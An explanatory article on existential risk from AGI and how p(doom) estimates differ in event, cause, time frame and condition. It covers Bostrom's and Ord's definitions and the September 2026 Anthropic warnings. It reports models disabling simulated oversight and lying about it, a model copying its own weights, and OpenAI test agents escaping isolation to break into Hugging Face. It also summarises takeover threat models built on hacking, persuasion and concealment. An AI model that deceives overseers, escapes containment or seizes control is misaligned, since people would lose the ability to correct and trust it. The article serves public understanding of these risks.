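# Existential risk from artificial general intelligence as the event behind p(doom)

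## What existential risk from AGI means

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence is the risk that very capable AI systems cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a skilled human. Many researchers, executives and commentators give their guess at how likely such a catastrophe is as a "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, and published figures range from zero to more than 99%. Much of that spread reflects disagreement about AI itself, but some arises because people define "doom" differently. Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

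### AGI, superintelligence and present systems

Definitions of AGI all compare machines with people, but differ over which people and which tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes AGI as a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) says a system must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues try to measure this by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people and combining the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI.

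The definition of AGI matters for any forecast that begins "if AGI arrives". According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, the systems of 2024 and 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard because their abilities are "jagged", strong on knowledge but weak on basics such as storing long-term memories. The same standard leaves out autonomous action, so a system could reach 100% and still be unable to pursue its own plans, an ability that most catastrophe scenarios require. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and is therefore a poor measure of generality.

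Superintelligence is a higher level of capability than AGI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including scientific creativity, strategic planning and social skills. Some writers reserve the word for a system that exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity.

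The argument that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction starts from a comparison with other species. Humans dominate other animals because human brains have capabilities that animal brains lack. An AI system that surpassed people at planning, persuasion, research and hacking would have a similar advantage over them. If it pursued goals incompatible with human interests, people might be unable to outplan it or switch it off, and an error that engineers would normally fix after the first failure would become permanent. An AGI as good as human AI researchers could take over the work of improving AI, and superintelligence might follow soon after.

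*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this position the "extinction doctrine" and describes two rivals. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" also expect superintelligence soon, but they think its operators will know how to control it by the time it exists, so the first state or company to build it could overpower everyone else. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without ever becoming powerful enough to end civilization.

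Bengio and colleagues also asked whether existing systems could cause a loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control, such as deception, long-range planning, evading oversight and copying themselves to new hardware. They would also need a tendency to use those capabilities against their operators, and people would have to deploy them with enough access and authority to do damage. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

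The laboratory evidence behind that judgement is mixed. When researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers gave a model access to what they presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and it copied them to new servers. But the agents of that time failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress, and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power.

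*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, repeats the conclusion that current capabilities are insufficient, but it cites the earlier report and so adds little independent support. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its agents had done it. The conclusion, which rests on evidence from 2025, may therefore understate what the newest systems can do. The incident was still not a loss of control in the defined sense, because people found out and could act.

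Even a true loss of control need not be existential, since "extremely costly" leaves room for recovery. Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios that vary widely in severity, the most severe being the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Some experts find these most severe outcomes plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

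### Bostrom's grid and Ord's shorter definition

The standard definition of existential risk comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applied the term to risks whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and intensity, how badly each member would suffer. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly.

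| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom counts some harms short of death as terminal, such as a lifetime prison sentence for one person or permanent enslavement for a people. The same reasoning extends to the permanent disempowerment of humankind, in which humans survive but can never regain the ability to steer their collective future. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world against human wishes, could end in either disempowerment or extinction.

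Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, drew the grid again with finer steps. Scope now ran from personal through local, global and trans-generational to pan-generational, the last meaning all or almost all future generations. Severity ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk had to be both crushing and pan-generational. This shifted the weight of the definition from the people alive at the time to everyone who might live after them, and Bostrom's case for giving such risks priority rests on that shift. He also divided existential risks into four classes:

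- **Human extinction**: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, which is a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible.
- **Permanent stagnation**: humanity survives but never gets that far.
- **Flawed realization**: humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination**: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

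These classes include many outcomes that few people would call doom. For example, a peaceful world whose technology levelled off forever would count as permanent stagnation. Bostrom also uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species *Homo sapiens*, so a transformation of humans into something else need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable.

A superintelligence that killed every human would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so that definition, read literally, would count the event as existential only if the machine's own future fell far short of what was possible. Bostrom evidently did not intend this reading in 2002, because he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the causes of extinction. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator,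 killing the person who asked. People who talk about p(doom) ordinarily count the death of all humans as doom, whatever the machines do next.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes three forms. The first is extinction. In the second, unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never rebuild civilization. In the third, unrecoverable dystopia, civilization continues in a terrible form that nobody can escape, such as a totalitarian regime that no one can remove. An AI takeover that left people alive but powerless would belong to this third form. Ord's probability estimate for AI covers all three forms, not just extinction.

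### The test of recovery

Humanity may recover from a global catastrophe, however terrible it is for those who live through it, but not from an existential one. Bostrom classed a conventional world war as a global catastrophe, and even a Nazi-style Reich if it lasted only a decade. He also did not consider a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan existential, because it could destroy the cities it struck but would not permanently thwart humankind.

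Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, apply the same test to AI. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible. They compare such risks to the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Their AI examples include malware that cripples a country's financial system and automation that destabilizes whole economies. Forecasters often use a stricter threshold, the death of 10% of all people within five years. Mass unemployment that killed no one could meet Grey and Segerie's threshold but not this one.

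The test is clear in principle but hard to apply because, unlike a death toll, a permanent failure to recover can't be confirmed until a very long time has passed. Bostrom acknowledges this difficulty for collapse in particular. One might expect people to rebuild civilization eventually even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why they would not. Forecasters who want a question that can be settled tend to count survivors instead, and some treat fewer than 5,000 as extinction.

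### Two paths to catastrophe

AI could lead to such an outcome along two broad paths. In one, humans lose control of AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, hide what they are doing and resist shutdown. In the other, humans misuse AI systems that work as designed, for instance to develop a biological weapon that once required a team of experts. Both can happen together if a person deliberately releases a highly autonomous system and then cannot stop it. Grey and Segerie add systemic risks, where harm builds up from the way AI spreads through economies and institutions, although no single system or person intends it. A forecaster who counts only loss of control should give a lower p(doom) than one who also counts engineered plagues and AI-assisted tyranny.

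### What a probability of doom has to state

There are no past cases from which to calculate these probabilities, so they are degrees of belief. Bostrom describes such a probability as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the evidence available now. A risk in this sense can be real even if the feared event later turns out to have been impossible. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but the test carried an existential risk as long as people could not be sure of that.

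A degree of belief is useful to others only if they know the event it refers to, the cause, the time frame and any condition that the speaker assumes.

*Taboo p doom*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that people often talk as if one number described both extinction and disempowerment, although the two plausibly call for different preventive measures and deserve different starting estimates. A comment on the post raises a second ambiguity. "P(doom)" normally means the chance that a bad outcome will happen, but a listener can take it for the chance that "we're doomed", meaning that the outcome is already unavoidable.

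The cause matters because AI is only one way civilization could end. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the subject typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. That range covers all causes, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so someone who accepts it could hold almost any view of AI's share.

The same belief about annual risk can give very different probabilities of catastrophe, depending on the time frame. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% in each year, given that humanity has survived until then. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Within a hundred years, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%.

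Conditions cause the most confusion, because many people give the chance of catastrophe *if* AGI arrives and leave the "if" unspoken. Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2050 and, given AGI by then, a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe. The second figure is a conditional probability, and the overall chance is the product of the two:

P(AGI by 2050) × P(catastrophe | AGI by 2050) = 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12

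The vertical bar means "given". The forecaster can truthfully give either 20% or 12% as their p(doom), so a listener who hears the two numbers from different people may wrongly think they disagree. The 12% also excludes catastrophes in the 40% of cases where AGI has not arrived by 2050. If the forecaster sees a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in those cases, from weaker systems or later AGI, they add 0.40 × 0.05, or 2 percentage points, for a total of 14%.

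Multiplying the probability of AGI by the probability that it would cause a catastrophe can also hide disagreement. One person may see a 90% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Another may put those chances at 10% and 90%. Both arrive at 9%, though they disagree about how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be, which both matter for policy.

### The origin of p(doom) and the listed figures

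The term p(doom) began as shorthand in the "rationalist" community, whose members try to improve their reasoning and often attach numbers to their beliefs. The earliest known use appears to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum central to that community. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the term as an inside joke among rationalists. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about the risks of AI. By December, the *New York Times* was describing p(doom) as a grim new metric in Silicon Valley.

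Public lists now place about forty names and percentages side by side, but the statements behind the entries show that the people listed were not all answering the same question.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is listed at 10–25%, which Axios describes as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". In September 2025 he spoke of a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly". Extinction would fit that description, and so might a terrible war or an engineered pandemic from which the world recovered. The phrase includes no date and could cover either loss of control or misuse.

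Bengio's entry is 20%, from a July 2023 interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC in which he also gave some of the estimates behind it. He put the chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade at 50%, and the chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale at more than 50%. Those two estimates multiply to more than 25%, so he presumably allowed for something else that lowered the result. The 20% includes misuse and already accounts for his doubts about the arrival of human-level AI, so his probability given human-level AI would be considerably higher. He described the outcome as "catastrophic", which is broader than extinction.

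The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives 5–50% and says that the answer depends on the definition of doom. He includes "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a causal role. That definition is broad enough that a nuclear war AI helped to start could count even if no AI system escaped control. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives 50% if someone creates superintelligence. Hinton gives more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% once he takes everything into account. According to Axios, he has said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

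Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs and a long-standing critic of these fears, has the lowest p(doom) on the lists, at less than 0.01%. The figure accompanies his remark that AI doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. That comparison makes extinction the event but gives no time frame, and the probability of an impact depends on one. Bostrom estimated that bodies at least a kilometre across hit Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a 0.02% chance per century, and most such impacts would be too small to kill everyone. Axios quotes a different comparison from LeCun, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This allows a much higher p(doom), since someone who gave nuclear war a 10% chance this century could agree with it and still hold a p(doom) of 1%.

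Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gives the highest estimates on the lists, from 99.9% to 99.999999% for the next hundred years. The long window helps explain why his numbers are higher than those of people considering the next decade or two, but not why they are so far from LeCun's. Even if both men were forecasting human extinction from AI within a century, LeCun's 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99.9% would still reflect a disagreement about what AI will be able to do and whether people can control it. Amodei and Bengio give nearly the same number, but nothing in their statements shows that they were estimating the same thing.

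## The September 2026 warnings of human extinction

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned of the death of every human, a much more definite event than "doom". Jacob Coxon resigned from the company on Tuesday, September 8, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. In a post on X, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who soften their language for the press express the same fear in private.

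Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied minutes later, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. His team studies whether AI systems will still do what people intend as they become more capable. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His personal estimate of the probability was ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, dated his post a day after Coxon's because it was already Wednesday in London.

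Coxon described what other people believed and did not give a probability. His word "could" implies only that they thought extinction was possible. The end of the decade was three or four years away, depending on whether 2030 is included. He did not think the outcome was settled. He was optimistic that companies could coordinate, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

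Hubinger's statement works better as a forecast because it specifies an outcome and a ten-year window, ending in September 2036. It sets only a lower bound, so he might believe 11% or 60%. Financial Express points out in *'AI could kill all humans'* that the estimate is his personal view, not an official Anthropic figure. In a follow-up post, he said that the risk from present models was low and that his worry was "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

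His figure already allows for the chance that superintelligence does not arrive, because he did not say "if superintelligence arrives". If he thought superintelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2036 and saw no other way for AI to kill everyone, an overall probability above 10% would imply a probability above 20% given superintelligence.

Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote that developers believe AI "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that this might happen in the next few years, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. He also said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The event he described is wider than Hubinger's because it includes "similarly bad outcomes", which presumably cover permanent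 disempowerment. Its probability should therefore be at least as high as that of Hubinger's event over the same period.

### Hinton's and Irving's estimates

On September 9, BBC *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he too would put the risk of everyone dying from AI in the next ten years above 10%. He replied that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit reported in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. Derbyshire repeated the figure, and he said "Yes".

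Hinton's answer was weak support for Hubinger's number, because Derbyshire had suggested the 10% figure in her question and Hinton said only that he did not find it unreasonable. That figure is at the bottom of the 10–20% range he had given in August, but this does not necessarily mean he had become more optimistic. Derbyshire asked about everyone dying within ten years, and p(doom) usually covers more outcomes and a longer period.

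Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, gives a much higher estimate. In a *TIME* essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" at about 50%.

The public lists of p(doom) figures give Irving's number as 50% *if* someone creates superintelligence, but the essay does not include that condition. Irving writes of "our odds of being killed by superintelligent AI", which makes superintelligence the cause of the deaths, so the 50% already includes his doubts about whether it will arrive. If he thought superintelligence was 80% likely, for example, an overall risk of 50% would imply a risk of 62.5% given superintelligence (0.50 ÷ 0.80). On the lists' version, the overall risk would be only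 40% (0.80 × 0.50). The two versions would agree only if he regarded superintelligence as certain. Irving thinks the time to pause AI development is now, so he presumably believes that people could at least delay superintelligence.

Irving says that human actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but he does not say when the deaths would occur. The last chance to prevent a catastrophe could pass in 2032, for example, and the deaths could come in 2045. His 50% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" therefore cover different periods. They would be compatible even over the same period, since 50% is more than 10%.

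Irving also says that he is not claiming precision. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language article based on a report in the British *Express*, he concluded several years ago that the risk lay between 10% and 90% and that he could not narrow it further. He later decided that the honest course was to take the middle. His 50% reflects ignorance about which account of AI is right. Good evidence could in principle move it a long way, whereas further study would not change the 50% that people assign to a coin toss, a process they already understand well. Irving doubts that such evidence about AI will come in time, and he expects his estimate to stay between 10% and 90% until humanity has either survived superintelligence or failed to.

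In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, it will kill everyone. Yudkowsky declines to express this as a percentage, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Because the claim is conditional, a reader who expects governments to stop anyone from building such a system could accept the whole argument and still have a low p(doom).

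Hubinger's minimum of 10% is not unusual among people who study the subject. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10% for extinction or a comparably bad outcome, depending on how the question was worded. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that in some circles, a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years would not be considered an extreme estimate.

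### How reports changed the claims

As the warnings spread, journalists and editors changed both the deadline and the speaker. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* puts the risk at more than 10% "this decade", although the article itself correctly says "within the next decade". Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), also wrote that three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". This matches Coxon's deadline but is about six years earlier than Hubinger's.

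The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credits Hubinger's estimate to Coxon and changes the period it covers. Coxon had not given a percentage, and Hubinger had not mentioned 2030. Chen's summary below the headline credits Hubinger and gives the right period. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* also wrongly credits the 10% to the researcher who resigned. The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, makes the opposite change to the period, misquoting Coxon's "by the end of the decade" as "within a decade".

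Changing the deadline from ten years to "this decade" more than doubles the claim if the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance over ten years would then mean about 1.05% a year, or about 4.4% between September 2026 and the end of 2030. At a constant annual rate, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over the full ten years. The actual risk is unlikely to be so even. Hubinger fears superintelligence, which does not exist yet, so he may well think that most of the danger comes in the later years, in which case the altered version exaggerates his claim even more.

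Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and led the team responsible for the problem he was describing, so readers might weigh his estimate differently from that of someone who had just left in protest. Coxon's post was viewed far more often, which may help explain the confusion. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), counted over 110 million views for it, while the BBC reported more than 10 million for Hubinger's.

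CBS News and others changed the event when they combined Hubinger's sentences into a 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans. Read literally, that is the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which might happen without anyone dying. Axios took Hubinger to mean the odds of extinction, which is the more natural reading of his post. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and wrote that "most people could die". This would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction, because some people would survive.

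Many readers thought the warnings were a form of advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and saying that a product is powerful enough to end the world may make it sound valuable. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt".

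A financial motive would be a reason to distrust Anthropic employees, but it would not show that their estimate was wrong. It is also a poor explanation for some of the speakers' warnings. Coxon was leaving the company and called its conduct irresponsible, and Hinton left Google in 2023. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that a leaked copy of Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". Companies use such warnings to disclose dangers to investors, often remote ones, so this one is poor evidence both for the theory that the warnings are marketing and for a high probability of extinction.

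### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

Prominent researchers had used the word "extinction" in public three years earlier. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, released a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war, Noema reported. Yoshua Bengio was among the signatories.

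The statement names an outcome but gives no probability, time frame or cause. Researchers who disagreed about all three could therefore sign it together. A person who put the risk at 1% could endorse it as readily as one who put it at 50%, because the loss would be so large that even a small risk might deserve priority. Gowers illustrates this with a calculation. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million:

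0.001 × more than 8 billion people = more than 8 million lives

This counts only people alive today and assumes that everyone dies in the event. The expected gain would be smaller if many people survived. Under Bostrom's definition, which gives weight to all future generations, the same reduction in risk would be worth far more. In 2026, Hubinger added a minimum probability and a date to an outcome that the signatories had left open, which turned a statement of priorities into a claim people could dispute.

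### What killing everyone would take

MyJoyOnline noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI might wipe out humanity. Wiping out humanity would be much harder than causing a global catastrophe. With more than eight billion people alive, a disaster that killed 99.99% of them would still leave over 800,000. Some forecasters define extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require killing all but about one person in every 1.6 million.

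In 2025, RAND, an American policy research organization, published a report by Michael Vermeer, a specialist in the security risks of new technologies, and his colleagues. They examined three ways AI might cause human extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate manipulation of the climate). They found that all three would require human action, and that even then "an actor would need to overcome significant constraints". They nevertheless concluded that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist cites the report against the September warnings and adds that the researchers thought the threats probably should be ruled out. This is the columnist's interpretation, and it goes further than the words quoted in the column.

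"Cannot be ruled out" is compatible with a probability of 0.001% and with Hubinger's 10%. How reassuring the RAND findings are depends on who the "actor" is. Constraints that would stop a terrorist group, or even a state, might not stop a system that was better than any human at science and planning, which is the kind of system that worries Coxon, Hubinger and Irving.

Vermeer doubts that anyone can quantify the risk of extinction. He says people present predictions of extinction as quantitative forecasts, but they are "better understood as prophecies" because each rests on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have likewise argued that such estimates lack a sound basis. If they are right, the objection also applies to very low estimates. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist's flat assertion that AI is not poised to extinguish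 humanity also rests on assumptions about future systems that nobody can test yet.

Irving approaches the question from the other direction. He starts with what an AI system would need to be able to do, and he thinks that four general skills would be enough. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his essay, lists them:

- **Hacking**, which would let the system take over computers and move between them.
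- **Persuasion**, which would let it manipulate people into acting on its behalf.
- **Concealment** of its thoughts from humans, which Irving says is increasingly common in the most capable models.
- **Planning and coordination** between many AI agents, which would make all of them more effective.

Irving says AI companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these. His list also bears on RAND's point about human action, because a system that could persuade or deceive people would not need a body. It could get humans to do the physical work. Optimists reply that this dependence on people is a weakness. They argue that even the strongest AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make it easy for authorities to crack down on the most dangerous attempts. Because authorities cannot crack down on a plan they have not noticed, how easy this would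 be depends largely on the third skill.

When Derbyshire asked Hinton how AI could kill everyone, he first declined to answer. If AI is much smarter than people, he said, "there's so many ways of doing it, I don't think it's worth speculating", according to the transcript in The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026). She pressed him for an example, and he mentioned manipulation through talk, biological and computer viruses, and cyberattacks. His answer suggests a general reply to studies like RAND's. An adversary that met an obstacle on one route would try another, combine several or wait for better conditions, so showing that three particular routes are difficult would not show that extinction is difficult.

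The reply is sound only if different routes have different obstacles. If ten routes each have a 2% chance of success and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. But if all ten depend on solving the same problem, such as reaching the last scattered survivors, an adversary that fails on one will fail on the rest, and the probability stays at 2%. Hinton's "so many ways" therefore adds little unless at least some of them avoid the shared difficulty. Each failed attempt would also warn people, who could then prepare for the next one.

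A separate dispute is whether people could respond in time. In the lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argues that shutting down a hostile AI is harder than it sounds, because the AI could have advantages in hacking, politics, robotics and new weapons. He compares an AI takeover to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents took control of the computers that were running their own test. He thinks the agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The incident is weak evidence about extinction, since the agents did not try to hurt anyone.

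### Extinction with and without intent

AI could cause human extinction without anyone intending it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, classifies scenarios in which AI leads to the death of "all or almost all humans" according to whether anyone intends it. An intentional case would be a group using AI to end humanity. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator would be an unintentional case, at least on the human side, because the person who gave it a mathematical problem wanted only an answer. Critch and Tsimerman present their scenarios as avoidable, and they hope publishing them will build public support for preventive measures. Immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research to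 work on AI safety.

Intent affects how difficult extinction would be. RAND's researchers wrote of an actor trying to "achieve that goal", who would have to find and kill people in every remote place where they might survive. If the deaths were a side effect, nobody would be searching for survivors, and some groups might live through the disaster. But a side effect could also be more thorough than an attack, because a system that changed the atmosphere or used up the land for its own purposes could kill people without finding them.

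The possibility of unintended extinction also weakens a common objection, which Gowers used in a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. He argued that AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants, and it was not clear that it did. Gowers now counts this among his "layer-1 arguments", the objections that people think of when they first consider the subject and that already have well-known answers. One answer is that a system can do harm while pursuing a goal that a person gave it. If humans stood in the way of that goal, the system might remove them to achieve it, whether or not it wanted anything as people do. Gowers does not claim that this settles the matter, because there are replies to these answers too, and he remains very uncertain how worried to be.

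An AI system that had taken control might also have no reason to kill the last survivors. A few million people without weapons, industry or computers could not threaten it, and hunting them down would take resources. Hubinger's prediction of extinction would then be false, even though humanity had permanently lost its future.

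## Toby Ord's estimate for the loss of humanity's potential

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential in the next hundred years, with or without killing everyone, at about 1 in 10. Unaligned AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," he said in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). An AI system that had taken control might keep humans alive because they were the most interesting thing within its reach, but if they existed only to serve its goals, humanity would still have lost most of its potential.

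### Ord's table of risks

Ord set AI beside the other threats to humanity's potential, and included a row for threats that nobody has foreseen.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
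| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| **All causes** | **1 in 6** |

The rows add up to about 19%, slightly more than 1 in 6 (17%), but the difference means little because Ord rounded his figures heavily. AI accounts for more than half of the total. He rated nuclear war a hundred times less likely than AI to destroy humanity's potential, partly because he knew of no established way that a war with the arsenals of the time would kill everyone or end civilization for good. His figure for nuclear war is the chance that it destroys humanity's potential, not the chance that a war happens or the number of people it would kill.

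Ord's estimates for natural risks have the firmest support. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. No such record exists for AI or engineered pandemics. Ord rates engineered pandemics far above natural ones mainly because somebody might design a pathogen to kill everyone.

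Ord called the figures his own subjective estimates. In the table's caption, he warned that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online commentary on the table, calls even this range surprisingly precise for the topic. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an estimate of 2% for AI, though below that range, was not very different from his own, since it would not take much evidence to move someone from one to the other, and both called for similar action.

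### From a 50% chance of AGI to 1 in 10

The figure for AI is the product of two others. Ord saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they did, he saw about an 80% chance that humanity would come through the transition in charge of its future, which left a 20% chance of catastrophe:

0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10

Ord based his 50% chance of AGI this century on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys of experts and the public, which gave similar numbers. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract from his book published in Nautilus, cites a 2016 survey in which leading AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Ord's century runs to about 2120, almost six decades later, so the survey would support a figure above 50%.

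Ord gave less support for the 20% figure. His main evidence was that the researchers trying to align AI with human values found the problem extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. He also rejected the view that such a dramatic claim deserves a probability near zero until somebody proves it. He argued that if humans are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet, nobody should assume that they will go on making the decisions. He thought a reasonable starting estimate for their losing control could lie anywhere between 5% and 95%. This is a good argument against an estimate of 0.1%, but it does little to favour 20% over 5% or 60%. With the same 50% chance of AGI, an estimate of 5% would give an overall risk of 2.5%, and an estimate of 60% would give 30%.

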